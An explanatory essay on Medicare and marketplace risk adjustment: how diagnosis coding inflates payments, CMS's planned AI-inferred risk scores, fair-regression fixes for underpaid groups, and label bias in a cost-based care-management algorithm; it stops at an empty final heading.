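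*Beyond Statistics* (Einav, Finkelstein, Kluender and Schrimpf, 2016) identified another problem with risk scores. A risk score predicts what someone will spend under a particular insurance contract, but people change their spending by different amounts when the contract changes. The study used data from Medicare's drug plans, where coverage at the time fell sharply once a member's annual spending passed a certain level. People with the same risk score could differ in how much they cut back.

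Suppose a formula correctly predicts that two people will each use $10,000 of care in a plan with low patient charges. If the charges rise, one still uses $10,000 because she follows her doctor's advice whatever it costs, while the other cuts back to $7,000. An insurer paid the same amount for both can profit by raising its charges, because higher charges make the plan less attractive to the first person and reduce the cost of covering the second. To prevent this, the regulator would have to predict how each person would respond to every plan that insurers offer or might design.

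## How does paying by risk score change the diagnoses recorded?

A plan can increase its profit by choosing its members carefully or by raising their risk scores. It cannot change anyone's age or sex, but it has a lot of influence over which diagnoses are reported to Medicare. Private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same patients, and economists call the size of that gap coding intensity.

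### What one more diagnosis pays

Suppose Ruth, the 72-year-old with mild heart failure, is not on Medicaid and also has unrecorded vascular disease with complications. The weight for that condition is 0.455. After CMS divides it by 1.079 and subtracts 5.9 percent, recording the disease raises her score by about 0.40. With a base rate of $12,000, her plan receives about $4,760 more for the year, though her care costs no more. If the plan spends $300 on each nurse's visit to look for such conditions, it recovers the cost as long as at least one visit in 15 leads to a diagnosis like Ruth's.

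A doctor who sees Ruth in traditional Medicare usually gets the same fee whether the bill lists two of her illnesses or five, so some illnesses never appear on a bill. CMS estimates its weights from those bills, then applies them to plans that are paid more for each illness they record. Medicare can therefore overpay the plans even if every diagnosis is true.

Suppose a disease adds $6,000 a year to a patient's costs when it is severe and $1,000 when it is mild. If doctors in traditional Medicare record only the severe cases, the formula will pay private plans about $6,000 more a year for each patient with the diagnosis. A plan that has 50 severe and 50 mild cases and records them all will receive about $600,000 for the diagnosis, although the disease adds only $350,000 to the patients' costs.

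### How plans find diagnoses

Even a lifelong illness counts toward a member's risk score only if someone records it again each year, and plans have several ways to make sure this happens.

In a chart review, a plan's staff or contractors search members' medical records for illnesses that a doctor mentioned but did not put on the bill. The plan then sends the extra diagnoses to CMS, sometimes without linking them to a particular visit.

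In a health risk assessment, which often takes place at home, a nurse or doctor examines the member and asks about past illnesses and current medicines. Hannah James and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2024 that 44.4 percent of Medicare Advantage members had at least one assessment in 2019. These visits can help patients, for example when a nurse notices that someone has stopped taking a heart drug. But the inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2024 that plans received $7.5 billion in 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in the assessments and in chart reviews linked to them. If an illness appears in no other record that year, it may have gone untreated or been too mild to need treatment, or the patient may not have it.

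Software speeds up this work by scanning doctors' notes, prescriptions and test results for signs of illnesses missing from the bills, then prompting the doctor to confirm them. A prompt may remind a doctor of a real kidney problem in an old blood test, but it may also lead a busy doctor to accept a doubtful diagnosis, especially if the plan shares the extra revenue with the practice.

AIS Health's *Trump’s CMMI Pick Says Claims History Should Be Enough for Risk Adjustment* (2025) quotes Abe Sutton, who went on to lead the CMS Innovation Center, describing a system of "haves and have-nots". He said very large plans have the resources to audit charts, coach doctors' practices and resubmit claims, while smaller plans do not.

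### Fuller recording and unsupported codes

People often call all of this upcoding, but they mean different things by the word. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) contrasts two definitions. Under the RAND Corporation's, upcoding is recording a patient as more complex than the recorder would if payment did not depend on complexity, so an accurate code can count. A narrower definition covers only codes for something more severe than the doctor diagnosed or treated. Dowd adds that recording a condition the patient never had is certainly fraud.

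Some of the extra diagnoses in private plans are real. A study by Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, used medical records and laboratory tests and found that diabetes was more common among private plan members. Plans may also record illnesses more completely than doctors in traditional Medicare, who have little reason to list them all.

Other patterns are harder to explain this way. Under the previous version of the formula, which paid more for complicated diabetes, plans reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did and complicated diabetes far more often. The plans with the highest coding intensity reported acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for demographically similar people. Among the 20 percent of plan contracts with the most intensive coding, angina was recorded 2.5 times as often as in traditional Medicare. MedPAC does not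 estimate how much of the total is fraud.

### Separating coding from sickness

People in private plans may be healthier or sicker than those in traditional Medicare, so comparing the two groups' average risk scores cannot measure coding intensity. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem by studying whole counties.

Suppose a county has 1,000 people on Medicare, whose average risk score would be 1.0 if they were all in the traditional programme. If 100 of the healthiest join private plans, the average rises among those who stay in the traditional programme. But the county's average stays at 1.0, because it still covers the same 1,000 people. It changes only if joining a plan changes which of their illnesses get recorded. If plans add 10 percent to a typical member's score, the county's average will be about 1.02 when 20 percent of people are in plans and 1.03 when 30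 percent are.

Geruso and Layton applied this idea to the years from 2006 to 2011, when private plans grew much faster in some counties than in others. Average scores rose where the plans grew. The rise came a year later, which is the timing expected if diagnoses were responsible, because each year's score uses the previous year's codes. The method would give the wrong answer if people in those counties were also becoming sicker for other reasons. But the part of the score that depends on age and sex did not rise in the same way, which makes a change in the population a less likely explanation.

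"Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment" found that members of private Medicare plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. An insurer that owns a medical practice can more easily get its doctors to record diagnoses that raise its payments.

### The $22 billion estimate

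MedPAC uses a simpler method on newer data. It compares the risk scores of private plan members with those of people in traditional Medicare, adjusts for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution, and attributes the remaining difference to coding. This estimate is too low if private plan members are really healthier than people of the same age and sex in traditional Medicare, and too high if they are sicker. MedPAC tried adding other variables, but the result changed little.

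By this measure, private plan members' scores were 14 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and MedPAC projects that they will be about 10 percent higher in 2026. The law has required CMS to correct for the difference since 2010. CMS first cut private plans' scores by 3.41 percent, and since 2018 the law has required a cut of at least about 5.9 percent. CMS may cut scores by more than the minimum but never has. The minimum applies until CMS bases its formula on data from private plans.

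The cut offsets only part of the gap. MedPAC's unrounded projection of the gap for 2026 is 10.3 percent, so someone who would score 1.000 in traditional Medicare scores 1.103 in a private plan. The cut lowers that to about 1.038. The remaining 4 percent is worth $22 billion. MedPAC puts the total cost of coding intensity from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

CMS leaders reportedly put the figure much lower, at 1.5 to 2 percent. If that also measures what remains after the statutory cut, the extra payment would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion. If it measures the gap before the cut, CMS would already be reducing payments by too much. Differences in data and method could explain a disagreement of about two percentage points. MedPAC lowered its own projection for 2025 by almost four points within a year, from 16.4 to 12.5 percent. About half of that change came from the first actual scores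 under version 28 of the formula, and most of the rest came from slower growth in coding since the pandemic.

### How extra codes attract members

Plans can use the revenue from extra codes to compete for members. A plan that bids less than Medicare's ceiling for its area receives part of the difference, called a rebate, and has to spend it on things such as extra benefits and lower charges. A higher average risk score raises the ceiling. MedPAC illustrates this with three imaginary plans that cover identical people, each of whom costs $900 a month:

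| Plan | Average risk score | Ceiling after risk adjustment | Monthly rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, fewer codes | 0.97 | $923 | $15 |
| Average quality, more codes | 1.03 | $981 | $52 |
| Top quality, fewer codes | 0.97 | $970 | $49 |

The top-quality plan's rating earns it a higher ceiling and a larger share of the difference. The plan that records more codes still has slightly more to spend on benefits, although its care is no better or cheaper.

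Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, coding ranged from about 8 percent below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. CMS's uniform cut of 5.9 percent therefore takes too much from some plans and too little from others. About half of insurers, with 16 percent of members, recorded so few extra diagnoses that the cut was larger than the payments those diagnoses added.

### What version 28 changed

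CMS can also make coding less profitable by changing which diagnoses count. When it designed version 28, it removed or limited conditions that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. Angina no longer affects payment, and every form of diabetes carries the same weight.

MedPAC could measure the new version's effect directly, because CMS calculated scores under both versions while it phased in the new one, version 28. In 2024, scores in private plans would have been about 18 percent too high under the old version alone and about 9 percent under version 28 alone. Version 28 lowered scores most for the insurers that coded most intensively and hardly at all for those that coded less than traditional Medicare, whereas a uniform cut lowers every insurer's scores by the same percentage.

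The improvement may not last. MedPAC has only one year of scores under version 28, and its projection does not explicitly allow for plans learning which diagnoses now raise their payments. When CMS introduced an earlier version that also removed diagnoses, coding intensity grew faster than usual between 2014 and 2015.

### Chart reviews and audits

From 2027, CMS will no longer count diagnoses that come from a chart review unless the plan can link them to a visit. This removes some of the least reliable codes, because a diagnosis without a visit gives little sign that anyone examined or treated the patient for it. Plans can still add diagnoses through home assessments, because those are visits.

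CMS and the inspector general also audit plans by checking samples of diagnoses against medical records. The inspector general's auditors focus on codes that are likely to be wrong. For instance, if a doctor's office reports an acute stroke but no hospital reports a stay, the patient probably had the stroke years ago, and the office should have used the code for a past stroke.

How much a plan must repay after an audit depends on whether CMS can extrapolate from its sample. Suppose auditors check 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and find $100,000 of payments for unsupported diagnoses, an average of $500 per member checked. The plan repays $100,000 if CMS can recover only what the auditors found, but $25 million if it can apply that average to all 50,000 members. CMS issued a rule allowing extrapolation in 2023, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in September 2025. CMS has since proposed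 changes to its audits.

Insurers argue that auditors hold them to an unfair standard, because traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported diagnoses. If some people listed as diabetic in those records do not have diabetes, the formula's weight for diabetes will be too low, and a plan that reports only true cases will receive too little for each. CMS rejected this argument in its 2023 rule. The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how many diagnosis codes in traditional Medicare are wrong and how much those patients cost.

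Audits also miss much of the problem. In the example of the 100 patients, an auditor would find good evidence for every diagnosis, and Medicare would still pay about $250,000 too much.

### AI billing tools in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar incentive. Medicare and many private insurers pay a fixed amount for each hospital stay, based on the patient's diagnoses and treatment, so recording a complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group. Hospitals increasingly use AI to read doctors' notes and suggest codes, and in 2026 they and insurers disagreed over whether these tools were making patients look sicker. The tools could raise recorded severity by finding complications that doctors had noted but human coders had missed, or by suggesting codes based on weak evidence.

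Hospitals were already recording more severe illness before current AI tools spread. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a research review, describes a study by Crespin and colleagues of about 38 million hospital stays in five US states. They attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the highest-intensity stays to changes in coding rather than sicker patients, and estimated that this brought hospitals an extra $14.6 billion in 2019. Any comparison of a hospital's bills before and after it adopts AI therefore has to allow for this trend. A more convincing test would compare similar hospitals that adopted the tools at different times, and have doctors check a sample of the added codes against patients' records.

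Something similar happened in nursing facilities after traditional Medicare began to base more of their pay on patients' diagnoses in 2019. *Too Sick to be True* reports that coding intensity rose, particularly in for-profit facilities, as did the recording of conditions that depend heavily on documentation. Some of this increase may reflect more accurate recording of complex patients, which was one aim of the change. A uniform cut could therefore penalise facilities that record illness honestly, much as it does in Medicare Advantage.

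### AI-inferred scores in LEAD

CMS plans to try a different kind of risk score in LEAD, its new programme for accountable care organisations. The programme is voluntary and runs from January 2027 to December 2036, according to CMS's *Request for Applications (RFA) Webinar* (2026). Each organisation gets a spending target for its patients in traditional Medicare. It keeps some or all of any savings below the target and repays some or all of any spending above it. A higher risk score can raise the target, so these organisations also have a reason to record more diagnoses.

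LEAD begins with conventional formulas and two features that limit the reward for coding. CMS bases most of an organisation's target on what its patients cost in earlier years, adjusted for the change in their average risk score since then. CMS also limits the change it counts to 3 percent for most patients and 4 percent for those with high needs. Suppose patients cost $12,000 each when their average score was 1.00, and the score then rises to 1.05. Leaving aside general growth in spending, the target would rise to $12,600 without the limit, but only to $12,360 with the 3 percent limit. An organisation whose average score was 1.10 all along gets no advantage from it in this part of the calculation, though a high score can still help in some smaller adjustments.

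CMS has also estimated new weights for patients without high needs. Their costs vary less, so the new formula gives more weight to age and sex and less to diagnoses. CMS expects this to reduce the need to spend money on coding.

In its published answers to questions about LEAD, CMS says it is developing an "AI-inferred" model to make scores more accurate and less reliant on diagnosis codes. In 2028 it will start showing organisations the new scores for their own patients without using them for payment. The AI-inferred score will count for one-third of the payment score in 2029 and two-thirds in 2030, and will replace the conventional score from 2031. The whole schedule depends on the model passing its tests. It covers older and disabled patients who do not have high needs or kidney failure, and CMS may later extend the approach to those with high needs. Wakely's *Risk Adjustment*, a guide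 to LEAD by an actuarial consulting firm, notes that CMS may adjust or remove the caps on score growth during the transition.

CMS plans to test whether the model predicts well for different groups of patients and types of provider, whether it consistently predicts too much or too little for important groups, and whether the resulting payments are stable. In its answers, CMS does not say what data or what kind of model it will use, or how an organisation could check a score.

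### Would a learned score be harder to game?

How paying by risk score changes the diagnoses recorded depends more on the model's input data than on its method. Franklin, a machine-learning model from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere, uses the same diagnosis codes as Medicare's current formula. According to Penn LDI's *Medicaid Risk Contracts In The New ACO LEAD Model*, the researchers trained it on a 20 percent sample of 2018 claims from traditional Medicare and tested it on costs in 2019. Its R-squared was 0.44, against 0.15 for the current formula. In simulations, using it in Medicare Advantage reduced overpayments by $750 million to $3.25 billion a year.

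That is a small fraction of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026, and the savings could shrink as plans adapt. Daniel Shenfeld, the study's first author, says that Franklin is not totally immune to gaming and that Medicare would still need ways to detect upcoding. Plans would find it harder to work out what each code was worth, because a diagnosis could add a lot to one patient's score and nothing to another's. But they could still submit a wide range of extra diagnoses and see which scores rose.

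A model could instead infer illness from the care patients use, such as their prescriptions and hospital stays. Pearl Health's *Cracking a $50 Billion Problem* argues that this would make it impossible to inflate a score without delivering care. Pearl Health, which works with doctors' practices that take on this kind of financial risk, published a proposal for "inferred risk" with Sutton in 2024, before he joined CMS.

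Gaming would indeed cost more. Adding a code costs almost nothing, while an unnecessary scan costs money, and in LEAD that money counts against the organisation's own target. But gaming might still be profitable. If a $200 scan raised the following year's target for a patient by $500, an organisation that kept all its savings would gain $300 overall, and Medicare would have paid for an unnecessary scan. To prevent this, CMS would have to choose signs of illness that are expensive or difficult to produce on purpose, so a hip replacement would be a safer choice than a blood test.

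Keeping the model secret would give only limited protection. From 2028, organisations will see AI-inferred scores for individual patients, and most will need at least 5,000 patients to take part. An organisation or its consultants could estimate what raises a score by comparing patients who differ in only a few respects. Doctors also need some of this information to understand and challenge a score that looks wrong.

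Asking patients about their health would give plans and doctors less control over risk scores. *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* (2025), a study in Health Affairs, tested a score that combined survey answers with a reduced set of diagnoses, and found that it would weaken the incentive to add codes and modestly reduce the incentive to select patients. Medicare would have to survey enough people to produce reliable scores and make sure that plans did not coach their members on how to answer.

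## Which patients does the payment formula underpay, and can it be fixed?

A payment formula underpays a group of patients if their care costs more, on average, than the formula predicts:

*underpayment = average actual cost − average predicted cost*

In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) give the example of people with mental illness or addiction who cost $10,000 a year on average but are predicted to cost $8,000. A plan loses an average of $2,000 on each of them, so it has a reason to deter them from enrolling, for instance by covering few psychiatrists. If formulas paid enough for people with chronic illnesses, insurers would compete to enroll them. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* describes how insurers might then advertise that they had hired the best specialists for a particular disease, but reports no such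 advertisement in any country with this kind of market.

### The largest gaps

Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined by Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment*, estimated underpayments under the ACA Marketplaces' 2019 formula, using records of a million privately insured adults for each year from 2016 to 2018. In 2018, the formula underpaid insurers by an average of $5,957 for each person with arthritis and $4,903 for each person with heart disease. The average gap was $3,785 for asthma and other respiratory conditions, $2,770 for mental illness or addiction, $2,583 for cancer, and only $481 for diabetes. Many people have several of these conditions, so the same loss can count towards more than one figure. CMS has since revised the formula, so today's gaps may differ.

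Payment formulas ignore many diagnoses, which helps explain why they underpay for some patients. In the data for Zink and Rose's 2019 study, 13.8 percent of people had a diagnosis of mental illness or addiction, but only 2.6 percent had one that Medicare's formula would have counted. A formula can underpay for almost every illness because it overpays for people who have none. *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems* (McGuire, Zink and Rose, 2020) found that the Marketplace formula underpaid for all 17 broad disease groups tested. About one person in seven had no diagnosis in any of these groups, and the formula overpaid by $2,258 for each of them.

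The gaps in Medicare look smaller. *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* (Bergquist, Layton and colleagues, 2019) applied a simplified version of an older Medicare formula to 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare. People with mental illness cost $607 more in 2011 than the formula predicted. Those who also had cancer, diabetes or heart disease cost $1,026 more than predicted, while those with mental illness alone cost $415 less. A plan that could tell these two groups apart would want to attract people with mental illness alone and avoid those who also had one of the other diseases.

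### Searching for combinations of traits

Researchers usually choose in advance which groups to check, so they can miss other underpaid groups. Zink and Rose (2021) developed a method to search for these groups. They calculated the formula's error for each person, then used decision trees to predict that error from age, sex and 12 chronic conditions. Each final branch of a tree is a group defined by several traits, such as people with heart disease, asthma and a mental illness.

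A single tree can pick up patterns that are due to chance, so Zink and Rose grew 1,000 trees for each year, an approach called a random forest. They built each tree from a different random sample of people and considered only some of the traits at each split. They kept a group only if it appeared in at least 1 percent of the trees in each of the three years.

The most underpaid groups had several chronic conditions, with estimated underpayments of $10,000 to $29,600 per person. For people with asthma, heart disease and a mental illness or addiction, the underpayment was as much as $12,000, more than the sum of the average underpayments for the three conditions. Overpayments were less than $1,000 per person in the overpaid groups, but healthy people are so numerous that small surpluses on them add up.

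The same search found no group that Medicare's formula consistently underpaid or overpaid. This does not rule out a gap like the one Bergquist and colleagues found in a single year, because the search excluded gaps that did not recur.

Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands have tried giving each underpaid combination its own weight, with mixed results. This sometimes made payments less accurate for other groups. Refining a formula's existing categories may not help much either. *Improving diagnosis-based cost groups in the Dutch risk equalization model* describes a redesign that raised the R-squared from 0.344 to 0.351, but mostly moved money among people who already qualified for extra payment. Adding variables can also give plans more ways to game the formula.

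### Making the regression pay for a group

Another remedy, fair regression, keeps the formula's variables but changes how the regulator chooses their weights. Medicare uses ordinary least squares, which minimises only the total squared error, so its average prediction can be far off for a group that has no weight of its own in the formula.

Suppose a formula covers 500 people and has only one condition category, severe mental illness. Twenty people have it and cost $20,000 each. Another 80 have a milder mental illness that the formula leaves out, and they cost $7,500 each. The remaining 400 have no mental illness and cost $4,500 each. Least squares predicts $20,000 for each of the 20 and $5,000 for everyone else. The predicted cost for the 100 people with any mental illness therefore averages $8,000, while their actual cost averages $10,000, as in Zink and Rose's illustration.

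The regulator can now require that the average prediction for those 100 people equal their average cost, and that total payments stay the same. The regression then minimizes squared errors among the weights that meet both conditions. In this small example, only one solution exists: $32,000 for each person with severe illness and $4,500 for everyone else. The group's average is now correct, but the formula overpays by $12,000 for each severe case and underpays by $3,000 for each mild case, up from $2,500.

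A real formula has dozens of conditions and can spread the money less crudely, but the problem remains. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* found this problem in the Dutch formula. When the constraint fully corrected the payments for people who had reported poor health, the formula overpaid by an average of 548 euros for everyone already classified as ill and underpaid by 183 euros for everyone else.

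A penalty is a softer version of the constraint. The regression minimises

*sum of squared errors + λ × group's average underpayment*

where the regulator chooses the number λ. A larger λ moves more money to the group. The second term becomes negative once the formula overpays the group, so a λ that is too large keeps pushing payments up after the gap has closed.

Zink and Rose tested these methods on 100,000 privately insured adults, using diagnoses from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. Least squares underpaid people with mental illness or addiction by $1,872. The constraint reduced that to $46 and the overpayment for everyone else from $293 to $4, while the R-squared fell only from 0.129 to 0.124. Much of the extra money came through conditions the formula already counted. For example, the weight for schizophrenia rose by 180 percent. With a λ of 10,000, the penalty left a gap of $232.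 With a λ of 30,000, the formula greatly overpaid the group and the R-squared dropped to 0.09.

The constraint reduces accuracy so little because individual spending varies by tens of thousands of dollars, so moving a group's average by $2,000 hardly changes the total error. But it always lowers the R-squared somewhat, as *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* points out, so a regulator who judged formulas by that number alone would reject it. The loss of accuracy can also be larger. In Zink and Rose's simulations, the constraint often performed badly when the formula had the wrong structure, and the penalty struck a better balance.

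The regulator needs to know who belongs to the group only when it estimates the weights, and even then not for everyone. *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets* cites studies that used survey answers, which are available for only part of the population, and past spending, though basing payments directly on past spending would reward waste. The Netherlands has already used constrained regression to correct payments for people with several chronic illnesses.

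### Fewer variables, with reinsurance for the largest bills

McGuire and colleagues asked whether a regulator could close these gaps while simplifying the formula. They used 2017 records of five million privately insured adults and removed all the drug variables from the Marketplace formula. They set aside 1 percent of payments for reinsurance, which covers 80 percent of a patient's costs above a high threshold. If the threshold were $500,000, a plan would receive $400,000 towards the care of a patient who cost $1 million. They also required payments for people with cancer, diabetes, heart disease or mental illness to match the costs of their care.

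The existing formula paid only 81 percent of the costs of people with mental illness and 83 percent of the costs of people with heart disease. The new formula paid slightly more than the full cost for all four groups. It also narrowed the gap between payments and costs for 15 of the 17 broad disease groups, and reduced the overpayment for people with no illness from $2,258 to $855.

To judge the whole system, McGuire and colleagues used a version of R-squared that counts reinsurance as part of the payment. It rose from 0.368 to 0.527 because reinsurance pays most of the largest bills after the fact, not because the formula predicts better. The formula's own R-squared, calculated on the costs that remained after reinsurance, was 0.364.

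They then used the lasso, a regression method that drops the least useful variables, to reduce the number of conditions in the formula:

| Condition variables kept | Fit, including reinsurance |
|---|---|
| All 94 | 0.527 |
| 49 | 0.508 |
| 38 | 0.493 |
| 30 | 0.369 |
| 18 | 0.067 |

The regulator could therefore drop more than half of the variables and still have a better fit than the existing system. With only 18 variables, the fit falls sharply, probably because too few weights remain to direct the extra money to the four groups. Replacing the constraint with a penalty kept the fit at 0.495 with 18 variables, but payments covered only 65 percent of the costs of people with mental illness.

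Removing variables from the formula gives plans fewer ways to game it. In the formula McGuire and colleagues studied, one prescription for certain drugs could add thousands of dollars to a plan's payment, which rewards overprescribing. But gaming the remaining variables can become more profitable. The weights for major depression and personality disorders more than doubled, so a plan would gain more from each extra diagnosis. Reinsurance also weakens a plan's incentive to control very large bills, because the plan pays only 20 cents of each dollar above the threshold. The researchers did not estimate how much these incentives would change plans' behaviour.

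A shorter formula can also create new underpaid groups. The version with 18 conditions leaves out haemophilia, and people with haemophilia cost $286,000 a year on average. Payments then cover less than 30 percent of their costs, so a plan loses more than $200,000 a year on the average patient. McGuire and colleagues reply that leaving out a condition does harm only if plans can act to avoid the loss. Plans probably can in the case of haemophilia, because patients depend on particular drugs and specialist clinics. The version with 30 conditions includes haemophilia.

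### When past spending is too low

These corrections aim to match actual spending, which is a mistake if a group spent little because it couldn't get care. In an extreme example from Bergquist and colleagues, insurers lose money on people with cancer, so they restrict treatment until each patient costs only $1,000 a year. The regulator then estimates a new formula from that spending and pays $1,000 per patient. The prediction is exactly right and the underpayment is zero, but a plan that offered proper cancer treatment would lose a lot of money.

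Medicare has some protection from this cycle because it estimates its weights from traditional Medicare, where private plans don't control access. But some people get too little care there as well. Bergquist and colleagues compared people in lower-income areas, who made up 60 percent of their sample, with people in higher-income areas. After adjusting for age, sex and health, they found that Medicare spent $162 less per person per year in the lower-income areas.

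A more accurate formula would make this worse, because it would cut payments to plans by $127 for each person in the lower-income areas, who already get too little care. The usual formula predicted costs of $10,055 per person in these areas, but actual costs were $9,928. When Bergquist and colleagues added a variable for living in such an area, the prediction fell to match the actual cost.

Bergquist and colleagues propose changing the data instead. The regulator first raises the recorded spending of everyone in the group by, say, 10 percent, then estimates the formula with the usual regression, holding total payments constant. The weights then reflect what the regulator wants plans to spend rather than what Medicare spent.

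This raised payments for the lower-income areas by only $25 per person. The formula had no income variable, so it could add money only for characteristics such as age and illness, which people in richer areas have too. Adding the income variable as well raised the payment to $10,922, although the study's figures imply that total payments also rose by about 6 percent.

The method worked better for mental illness, which is linked to several of the formula's existing variables. The table shows average payment minus average cost, so a negative number means the formula underpays. In the last column, Bergquist and colleagues constrained the formula to give people with mental illness the same total as they got from the change in the data.

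| Patients' chronic conditions | Usual formula | Recorded spending raised 10% | Constrained regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness only | $415 | $748 | $1,021 |
| Mental illness and at least one other | −$1,026 | −$257 | −$468 |
| Several, but no mental illness | −$32 | $29 | −$141 |
| Diabetes only | $677 | $426 | $492 |
| Heart disease only | −$101 | −$214 | −$247 |
| Cancer only | $217 | −$2 | $24 |
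| None of these | $273 | −$56 | $80 |

A 10 percent increase adds more dollars for expensive patients, which may be why changing the data did more for people who had another illness besides mental illness. The R-squared fell slightly, from 0.1138 to 0.1132. But total payments were fixed, so raising them for some patients meant lowering them for others, and both methods widened the gap for people with heart disease alone. Bergquist and colleagues call their choice of 10 percent arbitrary. Nobody knows exactly how much Medicare ought to spend on each group, so using this method would require a political decision about who should get more.

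### Race as a target but not a predictor

In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) applied similar reasoning to race. They used 2018 diagnoses to predict 2019 spending for 4.4 million people aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare who were not on Medicaid. By the usual definition, a formula like Medicare's overpaid for most minority groups, by $1,513 for each Asian or Pacific Islander person, $1,088 for each Hispanic person and $691 for each Black person. It underpaid by $448 for each American Indian or Alaska Native person and $129 for each white person.

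Reitsma and colleagues think the overpaid groups probably spent less because they had trouble getting care. To estimate what these groups would spend with equal access, they fitted a regression only to white people's records. They used it to predict costs for people in the other groups from their age, sex, county, number of recorded conditions and whether they first joined Medicare because of a disability. Reaching these targets would take an extra $604 a year per person for Asian or Pacific Islander people, $518 for Black people, $513 for Hispanic people and $300 for American Indian or Alaska Native people.

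They used constrained regression to reach these targets without changing total payments. Race helps set the constraints but is not a variable in the formula, so a plan receives the same amount for a Black patient and a white patient who match on everything the formula counts. The extra money comes mainly through higher weights for conditions that are more common in the minority groups. Most weights changed little, and half of the changes were between a $68 cut and a $30 increase. The R-squared fell from 0.127 to 0.126.

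A simpler method also reached the targets. It kept the weights unchanged, but added a fixed amount to the payment for each person in the four groups and subtracted a fixed amount for each white person, so payment depended directly on race. Constrained regression generally directed more money than this method did to people of all races in poorer counties, because people there are more likely to have the conditions whose weights rose. But under constrained regression, a plan may receive nothing extra for a Black patient who has none of those conditions, or whose doctor never recorded them. Reitsma and colleagues note that missed diagnoses probably make their estimates of the disparities too small.

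It is uncertain how much of the money would reach patients. Reitsma and colleagues did not study how insurers would respond, and Bergquist and colleagues assume that a plan paid more for a group will spend more on that group's care to attract its members. One reason to doubt this assumption is that disparities in access persist even though plans already receive $691 more than the average Black member costs, if they resemble traditional Medicare in this respect. A plan could spend another $518 on transport to clinics, but it could also spend it on advertising or keep some as profit. Medicare's 85 percent rule doesn't guarantee that the group benefits, because it covers each plan's spending as a whole.

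*Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), a policy brief by the same researchers, therefore calls for combining a new formula with other measures that limit such responses. Zink and Rose suggest such a measure for the underpaid groups their search found in the Marketplaces. The law would require insurers to adequately cover the treatments those patients need.

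## Does a low predicted cost mean a low need for care?

When a group's past spending is too low for its needs, payments to the health plans that cover it can also be too low. The harm is more direct when a hospital or plan uses predicted cost to decide which patients get extra help.

Much of this help comes through care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse, extra appointments and follow-up between visits. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive, so hospitals and plans rank patients by a score and consider those above a cutoff. UC Davis Health in California considers patients at or above the 60th percentile of risk because its outreach staff could not handle more patients, according to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*. Staff and the patient's doctor then decide whether the programme is likely to help.

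### Equal scores, unequal health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one of the most widely used commercial scores. By industry estimates, American hospitals and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital.

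The algorithm predicted each patient's total cost for a year from the previous year's insurance claims. It used age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. The gap in blood sugar alone was large enough to imply a 30 percent difference in death rates.

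Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme that treated equally sick patients alike. They replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. About 3,000 yearly scores in the hospital's data were above the cutoff, so roughly 860 places would have gone to Black patients instead of white patients. The exact figure depends on the measure of sickness, which was a count of chronic conditions in which controlled high blood pressure counted as much as heart failure.

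### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

A check on costs alone would have revealed almost no bias. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

The bias arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, a pattern that fits late or missed treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poor people can struggle to get care even when insured, because of transport, work or childcare. Mistrust and doctors' prejudices may also contribute. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients accepted more preventive care when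 researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

Suppose Ann and Beth each have four chronic illnesses. Ann sees her specialists regularly and costs $5,000 per illness, or $20,000 a year. Beth can't easily take time off work, so she misses appointments and costs $4,000 per illness, or $16,000. A model that has learned from similar patients predicts both figures exactly. If the programme takes people with predicted costs of at least $18,000, Ann gets a nurse, but Beth would need a fifth illness to qualify.

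This error is called label bias. The label is the outcome a model learns to predict, which here is cost. Label bias arises when the label stands in for the real target, such as need, and the gap between them varies by group. If everyone's spending were 20 percent too low, the ranking would stay the same and the hospital could lower its cutoff. But if only patients like Beth spend 20 percent too little, even a perfect prediction of cost ranks them too low. Leaving race out of the model does not solve this, because Beth's low past spending is still in the data.

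### Changing the target

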